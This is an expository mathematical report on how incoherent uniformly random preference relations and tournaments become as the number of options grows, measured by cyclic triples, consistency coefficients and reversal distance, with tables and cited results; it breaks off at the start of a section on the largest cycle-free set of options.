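# Incoherence in uniformly random preferences as the number of options grows

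## What is a random preference, and when is it incoherent?

In decision theory and economics, a preference is a comparison in which an agent likes one option better than another. An agent's preferences can be incoherent. For example, someone may prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea, and then no ranking of the three drinks agrees with all her preferences. Now suppose that preferences are chosen at random, with every possible pattern of comparisons equally likely. Whether they become more or less coherent as the number of options grows depends on how one measures incoherence and which patterns one counts as possible.

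The usual standard of fit goes back to the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions on preferences. An agent who meets all four acts as if it gave every outcome a number and sought the highest average. Two of the conditions, continuity and independence, concern lotteries, meaning options that yield one outcome or another with given probabilities. Where the options involve no chance, only the remaining two, completeness and transitivity, can fail, as niplav, in *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, points out. (niplav is a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, and the question about random preferences is niplav's too.)

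### Preferences as arrows

We can draw each option as a point, with an arrow from x to y wherever the agent prefers x to y. Any set of these arrows is a preference relation, whether or not it makes sense as a ranking.

If the arrows between the three drinks go from tea to coffee, from coffee to water and from tea to water, the only ranking that agrees with every arrow is tea, coffee, water.

Turn the last arrow round, so that it runs from water to tea, and the arrows form a cycle. Whichever drink the agent puts at the top of a ranking, she prefers some other drink to it. Three options in this state are a cyclic triple, and a trader could charge such an agent a small fee for each swap round the circle. Cycles need not come from carelessness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* recounts a case due to Schumm, in which an agent chooses between three boxes of Christmas ornaments,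 each with a red, a blue and a green ball. Box 1 beats box 2 on the red ball and ties with it on the other two. Box 2 beats box 3 on the green ball alone, and box 3 beats box 1 on the blue ball alone. Each comparison is sensible taken singly, and together they go round in a circle. (The trouble is already there within each colour. The red ball of box 1 is nicer than that of box 2, yet the agent finds both of them as attractive as the red ball of box 3.)

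If we delete every arrow that involves water and keep only the one from tea to coffee, the relation has gaps. Three rankings agree with the agent's one remaining preference, since water can go first, in the middle or last. A gap is often harmless. Someone who has to pick one of five things and knows which she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. Other gaps are harder to fill. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

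A pair of options can also have arrows in both directions, which represents indifference. Each arrow means "at least as good as", because nobody can prefer x to y and y to x at once. A lone arrow from x to y then represents a strict preference for x, while two opposite arrows mean that the agent rates x and y as equal. Indifference is different from the absence of a comparison, but both leave open which option should rank higher. This report therefore calls a pair with no arrow or with arrows both ways a neutral pair, and a pair with exactly one arrow a strict pair.

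### Completeness, transitivity and consistent orders

A relation is complete if every pair of options has at least one arrow between them. It is transitive if, whenever arrows run from x to y and from y to z, an arrow also runs from x to z. Neither property implies the other. The cycle of drinks is complete but not transitive. The relation with the single arrow is transitive, because it has no two arrows to chain, but it is not complete.

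A relation in which every pair is strict is called a tournament, after round-robin sport, where each player meets every other once and no match ends in a draw. A tournament without cycles is a consistent order, or a ranking of all the options from best to worst without ties.

In a tournament, every failure of transitivity is a cyclic triple. If x beats y and y beats z, but x does not beat z, then z must beat x, because one option in every pair beats the other. Any tournament with a longer cycle also contains a cyclic triple. Without one, the tournament would be transitive, so the first option in the cycle would beat the last, and the last could not beat the first. A relation with neutral pairs, in which neither option beats the other, can be intransitive without having a cycle. For example, x may beat y and y beat z, while x and z are neutral.

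Requiring a ranking without ties is a strict standard. Economists see nothing wrong with an agent who is indifferent between two brands of water, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions allow such indifference. niplav rules out ties because one of the procedures under study produces rankings without them. Under this standard, "incoherent", in the sense of "not a consistent order", covers indifference as well as cycles.

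The word "ordering" can also mislead. Every standard type of order in the Stanford Encyclopedia's table is transitive, from the preorder (the loosest, which allows both ties and gaps) to the strict total order. By definition, then, there is no such thing as an "intransitive ordering", and a preference drawn at random from the orderings without ties is never incoherent, however many options there are. Incoherence is possible only if preferences are drawn from a wider class of relations, some of which are not orderings.

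Some philosophers would object to the wider class. Donald Davidson compared preference with length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what anyone was measuring, and he held that the same is true of "preferred to". On that view, an agent with a cycle has no preferences among the options in it. This is a serious position about what "preference" means, but the counting does not depend on it, because each arrow can be read as a disposition to pick x when offered x and y, and such dispositions can form a cycle.

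### Two ways to draw at random

"Every pattern equally likely" has a definite meaning only after someone has fixed the list of patterns. Two lists matter most.

The longer one contains every preference relation. Among n options there are n(n−1) places for an arrow, since each option can point at each of the others. Each place is either filled or empty, so there are 2^(n(n−1)) relations. We can generate a uniform random relation by tossing a separate fair coin for each place and drawing the arrow on heads, which gives every relation the same probability, (1/2)^(n(n−1)).

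Each pair of options has two of these coins, one for the arrow from x to y and one for the arrow from y to x. Two fair coins have four equally likely outcomes:

| Arrow from x to y | Arrow from y to x | Meaning | Kind of pair | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | x preferred to y | strict | 1/4 |
| no | yes | y preferred to x | strict | 1/4 |
| yes | yes | indifference | neutral | 1/4 |
| no | no | no comparison | neutral | 1/4 |

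Each pair is neutral with probability 1/2, independently of the other pairs and regardless of the number of options. With ten options there are 45 pairs, and on average 22.5 of them give no guidance on which option should rank higher. Such an agent lacks many opinions, and many of the opinions it does have conflict.

The shorter list contains only tournaments. To draw a uniform random tournament, we flip one fair coin for each pair, and the arrow runs from x to y on heads and from y to x on tails. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) tournaments, all equally likely. This model is much older than the forum discussion. Moon and Moser used it in *Almost All Tournaments Are Irreducible*, a mathematical note submitted in 1961, to study the chance that the options cannot be split into an upper and a lower group with every arrow between the groups running downwards. If we draw uniform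 random relations and discard every one that has a neutral pair, what remains is also a uniform random tournament.

Both models treat the options as labelled, so patterns that differ only by a renaming of the options count separately. For example, the cycle from tea to coffee to water and back to tea counts once, and the reverse cycle counts once. Treating such patterns as the same would change the weights.

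Both lists include all n! consistent orders (n × (n−1) × … × 1), one for each way to line up the options.

| Options | Preference relations | Tournaments | Consistent orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 64 | 24 |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 120 |

niplav's counts are larger than those in the table, with 512 relations on three options and 33,554,432 on five, because niplav also allows an arrow from an option to itself. This adds n possible arrows and gives 2^(n²) relations, so each relation in the table appears 2^n times, once for every choice of self-arrows. Self-arrows don't affect which option ranks above which, so shares and averages over the whole list are the same either way.

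The table shows that the share of preferences that are consistent orders shrinks rapidly as options are added. With three options, 6 of the 8 tournaments are consistent orders and the other 2 are cycles. With five options the share is 120 in 1,024, or about 12%, and with ten it is roughly one in 9.7 million. Among all preference relations the share is far smaller, about one in 8,700 with five options. A new option added to n old ones can go into a ranking at n+1 places, so the number of consistent orders grows by a factor of n+1. It also adds n new pairs, which multiplies the number of tournaments by 2^n and the number of relations by 4^n. Going from four options to five, the factors are 5, 16 and 256. Allowing ties raises the number of rankings on five options from 120 to 541, which is still a tiny share of the more than one million relations.

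This test does not measure how incoherent a relation is. A relation on a hundred options fails it whether one arrow is out of place or every arrow is random. To say whether random preferences become more incoherent as the number of options grows, we need a measure of degree.

### Where the question comes from

niplav came to the question from a practical direction. Someone who wants to trade with an agent, help it or predict it may find that its preferences are inconsistent, and niplav (2022), in a set of notes begun in March of that year, looked for a way to repair such preferences while changing them as little as possible. One of the uses that niplav later gave, in *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, is an AI assistant that learns the wishes of a gambling addict and notices a cycle in them that loses him money at the casino.

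To repair the agent's relation, we count how many arrows we would have to add or remove to turn it into each of the n! consistent orders, and keep the order with the lowest count. Several orders often tie for the lowest count. In niplav's example, which had seven options and seven arrows, five of them in a loop, 49 of the 5,040 possible orders tied. That agent has 49 possible repairs, and nothing in its own preferences decides between them.

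That led niplav to ask whether having more options makes a relation more likely to have a single closest order, and whether the average number of closest orders, which niplav named "confusion", approaches some value. The forum version of the notes, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, still includes the forecast niplav made before computing anything: 50% that the number would fall steadily, 20% that it would rise steadily, and 30% that it would show no clear pattern. This uncertainty is understandable, because more options mean more arrows, which can help determine a ranking, but also more rankings to choose from and more places for the arrows to conflict.

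Confusion is one of three natural measures of incoherence. Another is the number of cycles, the simplest of which are cyclic triples. The third is the reversal distance, which is the fewest strict preferences that a consistent order can contradict.

These measures can disagree about which of two preferences is less coherent. For example, a tournament on four options a, b, c and d might have every arrow pointing from the earlier letter to the later one, except for an arrow from d to a. This tournament has two cyclic triples (a, b, d and a, c, d) and a reversal distance of 1, and the alphabetical order is the only closest one. If all the arrows are deleted, the agent has no cycles and nothing to reverse, so it is perfectly coherent by those two measures. But all 24 orders are now equally close, which is the highest confusion that four options allow. Since the measures can disagree on four options,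 they can also move in different directions as options are added.

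## How many cycles does a random preference contain?

In a uniform random tournament, a fair coin flip decides the preference between each pair of options. The preferences contain no cycles only if the flips produce a consistent order, which requires one option to beat all the others. A given option wins all n−1 of its flips with probability 1/2^(n−1). At most one option can do this, so a top option exists with probability n/2^(n−1). The remaining n−1 options must then have a top option of their own. The flips between them are independent of the earlier ones, so this has probability (n−1)/2^(n−2), and so on down to the last pair. Multiplying these probabilities gives n!/2^(n(n−1)/2), which is also the number of consistent orders divided by the number of tournaments.

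| Options | Chance that one option beats all others | Chance of no cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 31.3% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 18.8% | 2.2% |
| 7 | 10.9% | 0.24% |
| 8 | 6.3% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.0% | about one in ten million |

Each further option divides the chance of no cycle by a larger factor than the one before. The fourth option halves it, and the eleventh divides it by about 93.

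The cycles also get long. The thesis *Random Tournaments* includes Moon and Moser's result that the chance of the options splitting cleanly into an upper and a lower group is close to n/2^(n−2), or 3.9% for ten options. Whenever no such split exists, some cycle passes through every option, so with ten options the chance of a cycle through all ten is about 96%. There are usually many such cycles. The options can be arranged in a directed circle in (n−1)! ways, and each arrangement is a cycle only if n coins agree with it, so the average number of these cycles is (n−1)!/2^n, or about 354 for ten options.

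### Cyclic triples

Most of the literature counts only cyclic triples. This simplification is reasonable for tournaments, because any tournament with a longer cycle also contains a cyclic triple.

Two of the eight tournaments on three options are cycles, so the chance that a triple is cyclic is 1/4, however many other options there are. With n options there are n(n−1)(n−2)/6 triples, so the expected number of cyclic ones is n(n−1)(n−2)/24. This is 2.5 for five options, 30 for ten and 40,425 for a hundred.

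The number of cyclic triples grows roughly with the cube of n, while their share of all triples stays the same. A trader looking for cycles to exploit would care about the number, but someone who will only ever offer the agent three options, picked at random from the list, would care about the share. For that person, an agent with a hundred options is exactly as incoherent as an agent with three.

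The number of cyclic triples also stays close to its average. Its variance is 3/16 times the number of triples. Each triple has variance 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, and these variances add because any two triples are independent, even when they share a coin. For example, the triples a, b, c and a, b, d share the coin for a and b. If a beats b, the first triple is cyclic when b beats c and c beats a, and the second is cyclic when b beats d and d beats a. Each has chance 1/4, and they depend on different coins. The same holds if b beats a, so learning that one triple is cyclic doesn't change the chance that the other is. Triples with at most one option in common share no coin.

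This independence holds for any two triples, but not for larger sets. Among the 64 tournaments on four options, 24 have no cyclic triple, 16 have one, 24 have two, and none has more. If the four triples were fully independent, the chance of no cycle would be (3/4)^4, or about 32%, but it is 24/64, or 37.5%. The average and variance still match the formulas, at 1 and 3/4, because they depend only on single triples and pairs of triples.

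### The coefficient of consistence

Agents who have judged different numbers of options are easier to compare on a scale with fixed ends. In *On the method of paired comparisons*, Kendall and Babington Smith (1940) proposed the scale that statisticians still use, the coefficient of consistence. It is one minus the ratio of the number of cyclic triples to the largest number possible in a tournament on n options. The coefficient is 1 for a consistent order and 0 for a tournament with that largest number.

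The largest number of cyclic triples follows from the scores, where an option's score is the number of other options it beats. Every non-cyclic triple has exactly one option that beats the other two. An option with score s beats both others in s(s−1)/2 triples, one for each pair of options it beats. Adding up s(s−1)/2 over all the options therefore gives the number of non-cyclic triples, and the remaining triples are cyclic. *Extension of Hyperspace Selections* (2023) credits this rule to Kendall and Babington Smith. The rule is also faster than checking every triple, which takes a number of steps proportional to n³. Counting wins takes a number proportional to n², as Kułakowski (2017) points out in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*.

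The number of cyclic triples is largest when the sum of s(s−1)/2 over all options is smallest, where s is the number of comparisons an option wins. The total number of wins is fixed at n(n−1)/2. If one option has at least two more wins than another, moving a win from the first to the second lowers the sum, so the sum is smallest when the wins are spread as equally as possible. With an odd number of options, each can win (n−1)/2 comparisons, for example if the options are placed in a circle and each beats the next (n−1)/2. The maximum number of cyclic triples is then (n³−n)/24. With an even number, the most equal split has half the options winning one more comparison than the other half, and the maximum is (n³−4n)/24.

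The average coefficient of a uniform random tournament is 3/(n+1) for odd n and 3/(n+2) for even n. The coefficient is one minus the ratio of the cycle count to its maximum, and the expected count is n(n−1)(n−2)/24. For odd n the maximum is n(n−1)(n+1)/24, so the average ratio is (n−2)/(n+1). For even n the maximum is n(n−2)(n+2)/24, so the average ratio is (n−1)/(n+2).

| Options | Triples | Average number cyclic | Most that can be cyclic | Most, as a share | Average coefficient |
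|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 100% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 6 | 20 | 5 | 8 | 40% | 0.375 |
| 7 | 35 | 8.75 | 14 | 40% | 0.375 |
| 8 | 56 | 14 | 20 | 35.7% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 120 | 30 | 40 | 33.3% | 0.25 |
| 100 | 161,700 | 40,425 | 41,650 | 25.8% | 0.029 |

The average falls in steps because it is the same for each even number of options and the odd number after it. With an even number of options, the wins cannot be divided equally, which lowers the maximum number of cycles. Going from four options to five makes an equal division possible, and this raises the largest possible share of cycles by exactly as much as the extra option would otherwise lower it.

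The number of cyclic triples also varies considerably around its average when n is small. Of the 1,024 tournaments on five options, 120 have no cyclic triple, 120 have one, 240 have two, 240 have three, 280 have four and 24 have the maximum of five. The average coefficient is 0.5, but the most common value is 0.2.

On this measure, random preferences become less coherent as options are added, and in the limit they are as incoherent as preferences can be. This happens because the largest share of cyclic triples that any agent could reach falls from 100% towards 25%, while the random agent's share stays at 25% in every row of the table.

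Coin flips come so close to the maximum because they keep the scores near (n−1)/2. For odd n, the number of cyclic triples falls short of the maximum by half the sum of the squared distances between the scores and (n−1)/2. With 101 options, each option beats 50 others on average, with a standard deviation of only 5. In general, each score has variance (n−1)/4, so the expected shortfall is n(n−1)/8. The shortfall grows with the square of n while the maximum grows with the cube, and their ratio is again 3/(n+1).

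*Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) uses a version of the coefficient that replaces the maximum number of cycles with a quarter of all triples. Its average for fair coins is exactly 0 at every n, but small tournaments can score below zero. With three options, an order scores 1 and a cycle scores −3, and orders are three times as common, so the average is 0. The two versions agree for large n, so the steady decline from 0.75 comes from how Kendall and Babington Smith's scale treats short lists of options.

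Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, objected that Kendall and Babington Smith had justified counting cyclic triples only by its simplicity and convenience. He used the reversal distance instead. The objection has some merit, because a single misplaced arrow can create many cyclic triples. In the earlier example with four options, an arrow from the last option to the first created two, and with a hundred options it would create 98.

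### Large numbers of options, and coins that are not fair

Kendall and Babington Smith calculated the first four moments of the number of cyclic triples when fair coins decide the preferences, and in 1947 Moran proved that its distribution approaches the normal curve as n grows. With a hundred options, the number has a mean of 40,425 and a standard deviation of about 174. Roughly 95% of random tournaments of that size therefore have between 24.8% and 25.2% of their triples in cycles, so an agent with coin-flip preferences over a hundred options has almost no chance of looking coherent by luck.

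Real comparisons are rarely fair coin flips, because some options are better than others. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya study a much wider family of random tournaments, in which each option has a hidden position drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a fixed function gives the probability that an option at position x beats one at position y. Fair coin flips are the special case where the function is 1/2 everywhere.

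In the Condorcet model, a true ranking exists and the better option wins each comparison with the same probability p. Suppose that a is truly better than b and b is truly better than c. The cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a has probability p²(1−p), and the opposite cycle has probability p(1−p)², so the three options form a cycle with probability p(1−p). In the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, each option has a positive worth and wins a comparison with probability equal to its worth divided by the combined worth of the two options. In a rock–paper–scissors model, the options fall into three groups, every member of one group beats every member of the next, and a fair coin decides each pair within a group.

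| Model | Expected share of triples that are cyclic | Coefficient for large n | Typical size of fluctuations in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins | 25% | 0 | n^(3/2) |
| Condorcet, better option wins 70% of the time | 21% | 0.16 | n² |
| Bradley–Terry–Luce, worth equal to position | about 17% | about 0.33 | n^(5/2) |
| Rock–paper–scissors groups | 25% | 0 | n² |

In the second row, an agent who follows a true ranking in 70% of comparisons has only slightly fewer cyclic triples than an agent who has no ranking at all. The coefficient for this model is 1 − 4p(1−p), which equals (2p−1)², so it stays low until p is well above one half. It is only 0.64 at p = 0.9.

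A coefficient near 0 does not show that preferences are random. The agent in the last row, which has rock–paper–scissors preferences, is highly predictable, yet on average a quarter of its triples are cyclic, the same as with fair coins. The large-n coefficient is 0 whenever options at every hidden position win half their comparisons on average, as they do in both cases.

The count varies least when the coins are fair. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya prove that there are three regimes. If options at some positions tend to lie in more cyclic triples than options at others, the count depends mainly on which positions the options receive. Its fluctuations are then of order n^(5/2), with a normal distribution in the limit. If every position is equally prone to cycles but the coins are not all fair, the fluctuations are of order n², and the limit is normal only for the Condorcet model. In the rock–paper–scissors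 case, the limiting distribution is bounded above and has a long tail towards fewer cycles. Fluctuations as small as n^(3/2) occur only for fair coins, apart from the trivial case of a perfect ranking, where the count is always zero. Outside that trivial case, the average count grows like n³, so the variation in the share of cyclic triples shrinks as n grows in every regime, and it shrinks fastest for fair coins.

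The right margin of error for estimating the underlying coefficient from a single set of comparisons depends on the regime, so Chatterjee and Bhattacharya's procedure first tests which regime applies. The test for fair coins uses a theorem of Coregliano and Razborov and is based on the share of four-option sets that form consistent orders. The expected share is 37.5% for fair coins, as in the first table above, and differs for every other model in the family. It is about 46% for the rock–paper–scissors model, by direct calculation. In simulations with 1,000 options, the procedure's 95% intervals contained the true coefficient in 93 to 98 of 100 trials for each of four models.

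### Counting when some pairs are neutral

All of this assumes that the agent strictly prefers one option in every pair. If the agent can be indifferent, a triple can be incoherent without being a cycle, and the maximum that Kendall and Babington Smith divided by no longer applies. Jensen and Hicks, and later Iida, proposed ways to handle ties. Kułakowski worked out how inconsistent a set of comparisons with ties can be.

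In his scheme, the agent compares every pair and may declare a tie. A triple is consistent if all three options tie, if two tie and the third is better than both or worse than both, or if the three are ranked without ties. There are three inconsistent patterns. The first is a cycle. In the second, x is better than y and y is better than z, but x ties with z. In the third, x ties with y and y ties with z, but x is better than z.

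Ties allow far more inconsistency. Without ties, at most two of the four triples on four options can be inconsistent. With ties all four can be, for example when a beats b, c beats d and every other pair is tied. For larger n, the most inconsistent preference divides the options into two halves, makes each half as cyclic as possible and ties every two options from different halves. Every triple can be inconsistent for up to six options. Beyond six, the largest possible share falls towards 81.25%, compared with 25% for tournaments. Kułakowski's index is one minus the ratio of the number of inconsistent triples to the maximum possible with ties.

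We can apply the same rules to a uniform random relation, in which each pair is neutral with probability 1/2. All three pairs are strict in 1/8 of triples, and a quarter of those are cycles, so 1/32 of all triples, about 3%, are cyclic. The inconsistent share is much larger if we treat every neutral pair as a tie. Triples with exactly one strict pair make up 3/8 of the total and are always inconsistent. Triples with two strict pairs make up another 3/8 and are inconsistent half the time. Adding the cycles gives 12/32 + 6/32 + 1/32 = 19/32, or about 59%. Neither share depends on n. The average of Kułakowski's index still declines, from 0.41 for up to six options, but it levels off near 0.27 rather than 0 because random relations stay well short of the worst case.

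The 59% figure probably overstates the incoherence. Half of the neutral pairs in a uniform random relation are gaps, where the agent has made no comparison, and Kułakowski's rules are for agents who have compared everything. An agent who prefers x to z and has never compared either with y is not being inconsistent. Kułakowski mentions the alternative of breaking each tie with a coin flip, but rejects it as arbitrary. If we do this to every neutral pair of a uniform random relation, every pair becomes strict, with both directions equally likely. The result is a uniform random tournament, in which a quarter of the triples are cyclic on average.

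## How many preferences must be reversed to make a random preference consistent?

The reversal distance of a preference is the smallest number of its strict preferences that a consistent order can contradict. It measures how much the agent would have to change to remove the conflicts, whereas the number of cyclic triples measures only how widespread they are. To find the reversal distance, we rank the options from best to worst, count the strict preferences for a lower-ranked option over a higher-ranked one, ignoring neutral pairs, and look for the ranking with the smallest count.

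For tournaments, the reversal distance is also called the Slater index. In graph theory, it is the size of a minimum feedback arc set, which is a smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles. *All feedback arc sets of a random Turán tournament* (Nassar and Yuster, 2021) observes that the minimum number is the same whether we remove arrows or reverse them. After we remove a smallest set, the remaining arrows all agree with some order. Each removed arrow runs against that order, since otherwise we could have kept it, so reversing the removed arrows makes every arrow agree.

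There is also a statistical reason to use this measure. In the Condorcet model, if the better option wins more than half the time, each arrow that a candidate ranking contradicts makes that ranking less likely. The closest order is therefore the most likely true ranking, as *Inference of rankings planted in random tournaments* (Kunisky, Spielman and Yu, 2024) shows. Coin-flip preferences have no true ranking to recover, so which order is closest is due only to chance.

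### Three, four and five options

We can find the reversal distance by hand in small cases, using a recursion. If we rank an option first, we must reverse every comparison it loses, and then reverse as few comparisons as possible among the remaining options to make them consistent. The reversal distance is therefore the minimum, over all choices of the first option, of the number of comparisons that option loses plus the reversal distance of the remaining options.

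With three options, only the two cycles need a reversal. Whichever option in a cycle we rank first loses to one of the others, and the remaining two can be ranked by the preference between them, so each cycle needs exactly one reversal.

With four options, the 40 tournaments that contain a cycle all have distance 1. In 8 of them, three options form a cycle and the fourth beats them all. In another 8, the fourth loses to them all. In the remaining 24, two options win twice and two win once. If A and B are the options with two wins and A beats B, then B beats both of the weaker options, so there is no cycle among those three. A loses only one comparison, and reversing it puts A first and makes the preference consistent.

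With five options, there are 24 tournaments in which every option wins two comparisons and loses two. Ranking any option first takes two reversals, and the remaining four options need one more, so the total is 3. In every other tournament, some option loses at most once. Ranking that option first takes at most one reversal, and the remaining four never need more than one, so the total is at most 2.

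| Options | No reversal | One | Two | Three | Average distance | Average as share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 25% | – | – | 0.25 | 8.3% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 62.5% | – | – | 0.625 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 11.7% | 46.9% | 39.1% | 2.3% | 1.320 | 13.2% |

*Dominant tournament families* (Yuster, 2020) provides an independent check on the last two rows of the table. It lists the 4 kinds of tournament on four options and the 12 kinds on five, where tournaments that differ only by a renaming of the options are the same kind. For each kind, it gives a polynomial for its probability when every arrow follows a hidden ranking with a fixed probability. If each arrow points against the ranking with a small probability e, a tournament with reversal distance k needs at least k such errors, so the lowest power of e in its polynomial gives k. When every arrow is a fair coin flip, the total probability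 of the kinds at each distance matches the table.

The share of tournaments that need exactly one reversal is 25% for n = 3 options, 62.5% for n = 4 and 46.9% for n = 5. Reversing one arrow in a consistent order gives another consistent order if the two options are neighbours. If exactly one option lies between them, the result has a single cyclic triple and can be reached from three different orders. If more options lie between them, the result has several cyclic triples that share only the reversed arrow, so it can be reached from only one order. Adding up these cases, the share of tournaments that need exactly one reversal is the chance of no cycle multiplied by (n−2)(3n−7)/6.

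The share of random preferences that need exactly one reversal is the chance of no cycle times a multiplier, which is 1/3, 5/3 and 4 for three, four and five options. The multiplier grows only with the square of n, while the chance of no cycle falls much faster, so the share drops to 16% for six options, 2.8% for seven and about one in 316,000 for ten. The share also falls towards zero for any other fixed number of reversals k. There are n! consistent orders and a limited number of ways to choose k of the n(n−1)/2 arrows to reverse in each. The product of these two numbers is the most tournaments that k reversals can produce, and it grows far more slowly than the total number of tournaments.

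The last column of the table rises in each row, and the average share of pairs that must be reversed can never fall when we add an option. Suppose we have a tournament on n+1 options and a smallest set of reversals that makes it consistent. If we leave out one option, the reversals among the others still make the smaller tournament consistent. Averaged over all the options we could leave out, a fraction (n−1)/(n+1) of the reversals remains, and so does the same fraction of the pairs. The share of pairs that must be reversed in the larger tournament is therefore at least the average share for the smaller ones. Leaving an option out of a uniform random tournament gives another uniform random tournament, so the average share for n+1 options is at least the average share for n.

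### Large numbers of options

The average share cannot rise above one half. Any order and its reverse contradict each arrow exactly once between them, so one of the two contradicts at most half of the arrows, or n(n−1)/4. Large random tournaments come close to this ceiling. According to Nassar and Yuster, the distance is almost surely

n(n−1)/4 − C·n^(3/2),

apart from terms that grow more slowly than n^(3/2). Nobody knows the exact value of the constant C. Since the number of pairs grows with n², the n^(3/2) term becomes negligible as a share, and the share of preferences that must be reversed approaches 50%.

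The first part of the proof constructs an order that agrees with more than half of the pairwise preferences, by an amount that grows like n^(3/2). The second part shows that no order does much better.

Erdős and Moon (1965), in *On Sets of Consistent Arcs in a Tournament*, build a good order by ranking first an option that beats at least half of the others, then repeating this with the options that remain. With 100 options, this order agrees with at least 2,500 of the 4,950 arrows, which is only 25 more than half. With n options, the guaranteed gain over half is about n/4.

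This guarantee is weak because it uses only the fact that some option does at least as well as average. Chance produces larger imbalances, and Joel Spencer showed in 1971 that every tournament has an order with a gain of order n^(3/2). Zhou (2026), in *The optimal constant for minimum weight feedback arc sets in oriented graphs*, gives a short proof that builds on a method of Berger and Shor. We go through the options in random order and compare each one with those not yet placed. If it beats more of them than it loses to, it takes the highest free place in the ranking, and otherwise it takes the lowest. Each placement adds the difference between these wins and losses to the gain.

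When k unplaced options remain, the difference between agreements and contradictions comes from k coin flips and averages about 0.8√k. Summed over all placements, this gives about 0.53·n^(3/2) more agreements than contradictions, so the number of contradictions is about 0.27·n^(3/2) below half the number of pairs. The imbalances could be smaller in tournaments that are not random, but Zhou proves that the distance is never more than n(n−1)/4 − (√2/12)·n·√(n−1). The cyclic triple meets this bound exactly.

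Ranking the options by their number of wins is even simpler and does slightly better on random tournaments. The coin flip between two options gives one of them an extra win, which makes that option more likely to rank higher. The ranking therefore agrees with any given arrow with probability about 1/2 + 0.56/√n, and its average gain is about 0.28·n^(3/2).

For the other half of the proof, Erdős and Moon fix an order before the coins are flipped. The number of arrows that contradict this order then has the same distribution as the number of heads in M = n(n−1)/2 flips. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this number is at least s below M/2 is at most exp(−2s²/M). By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the n! orders is contradicted by so few arrows is at most n!·exp(−2s²/M). This becomes tiny once s is slightly larger than ½·√(n³ ln n), so the distance of almost every large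 tournament is within about that amount of M/2.

This argument leaves an extra factor of √(ln n) because it treats the n! orders as separate chances to succeed, when similar orders agree and disagree with mostly the same arrows. Spencer later removed the factor, and de la Vega found a simpler proof with a better constant in 1983. The factor can be removed by choosing the order in stages. We first decide which half of the options goes on top. There are at most 2^n ways to do this, and the choice determines whether the order agrees with each of the roughly n²/4 arrows between the halves. We then split each half into an upper and a lower part, and keep splitting. The number of possible splits grows to at most 4^n and then 8^n, but the number of arrows settled halves at each stage. A union bound limits the gain to about 0.29·n^(3/2) in each of the first two stages, 0.25·n^(3/2) in the third,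 0.21·n^(3/2) in the fourth, and so on. These limits add up to about 1.73·n^(3/2), which matches the constant in de la Vega's theorem. For random tournaments, C therefore lies between about 0.28 and 1.73.

*Asymptotic Lower Bounds for the Feedback Arc Set Problem in Random Graphs* (Diamond, Kon and Raphael, 2024) gives a bound that still has the logarithm but holds at every n, with a known and very small chance of failure. The table shows what these results imply for two sizes.

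| | 100 options | 10,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 4,950 | 49,995,000 |
| Half of the pairs | 2,475 | 24,997,500 |
| Upper bound for every tournament (Zhou) | 2,357 | 24.88 million |
| Upper bound on the random average (ranking by wins) | 2,195 | 24.72 million |
| Lower bound for almost all random tournaments (Diamond and colleagues) | 1,407 | 23.48 million |

With 100 options, an agent with coin-flip preferences must therefore reverse between 28% and 44% of them on average. With 10,000 options, the range is 47% to 49.4%. If we accept a 1% chance that the lower limits fail, the union bound raises them to 1,520 reversals (30.7%) for 100 options and 23.56 million (47.1%) for 10,000. De la Vega's theorem gives weaker limits at these sizes and becomes stronger than the bound of Diamond and colleagues only at about 160,000 options.

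Kathrin Hanauer's 2010 master's thesis provides some experimental evidence on where in the range the average lies. It tested eight algorithms on random graphs, with 20 graphs of each size, including tournaments with up to 100 options. Diamond and colleagues noticed, partly by chance, that the midpoint between M/2 and their lower bound closely matches her averages. For 100 options, this formula gives about 1,940 reversals, or 39% of pairs. I would treat this as a rough estimate, since the formula was fitted by eye to results from algorithms that may have missed the best order. The formula also contains the factor √(ln n), so it must fail for large enough n, although it conflicts with de la Vega's theorem only beyond 10^20 options.

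A ranking can agree with most preferences even when they are random. With five options, the closest ranking agrees with 87% of them on average, and with 100 options it agrees with about 61%, if the estimate is right. As the number of options grows, agreement falls toward 50%, the average for a ranking chosen without looking at the preferences.

Almost every large tournament is nearly as hard to rank as any tournament can be, but it is difficult to write down a specific one and prove that it has this property. Erdős and Moon noted that their argument proves such tournaments exist but does not produce an example. *A constructive solution to a problem of ranking tournaments* (2019) builds many of them from objects in combinatorial design theory, and notes that few explicit constructions were known before.

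Neutral pairs make the distance smaller, but it still grows with the number of options. In a uniform random relation on three options, only a cyclic triple requires a reversal, so the average distance is 1/32. On four options it is about 0.12. These averages are 2.1% and 4.0% of the average number of strict pairs, compared with 8.3% and 10.4% for tournaments. With many options, the distance still approaches half of the strict pairs, or a quarter of all pairs. The theorem of Diamond and colleagues covers this case too, because it requires only that the number of strict pairs grow faster than n ln n, and here it grows as n².

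### The largest set of options without a cycle

An agent could also remove its cycles by ignoring some of the options. The relevant measure is then the size of the largest set of options over which its preferences form a consistent order.

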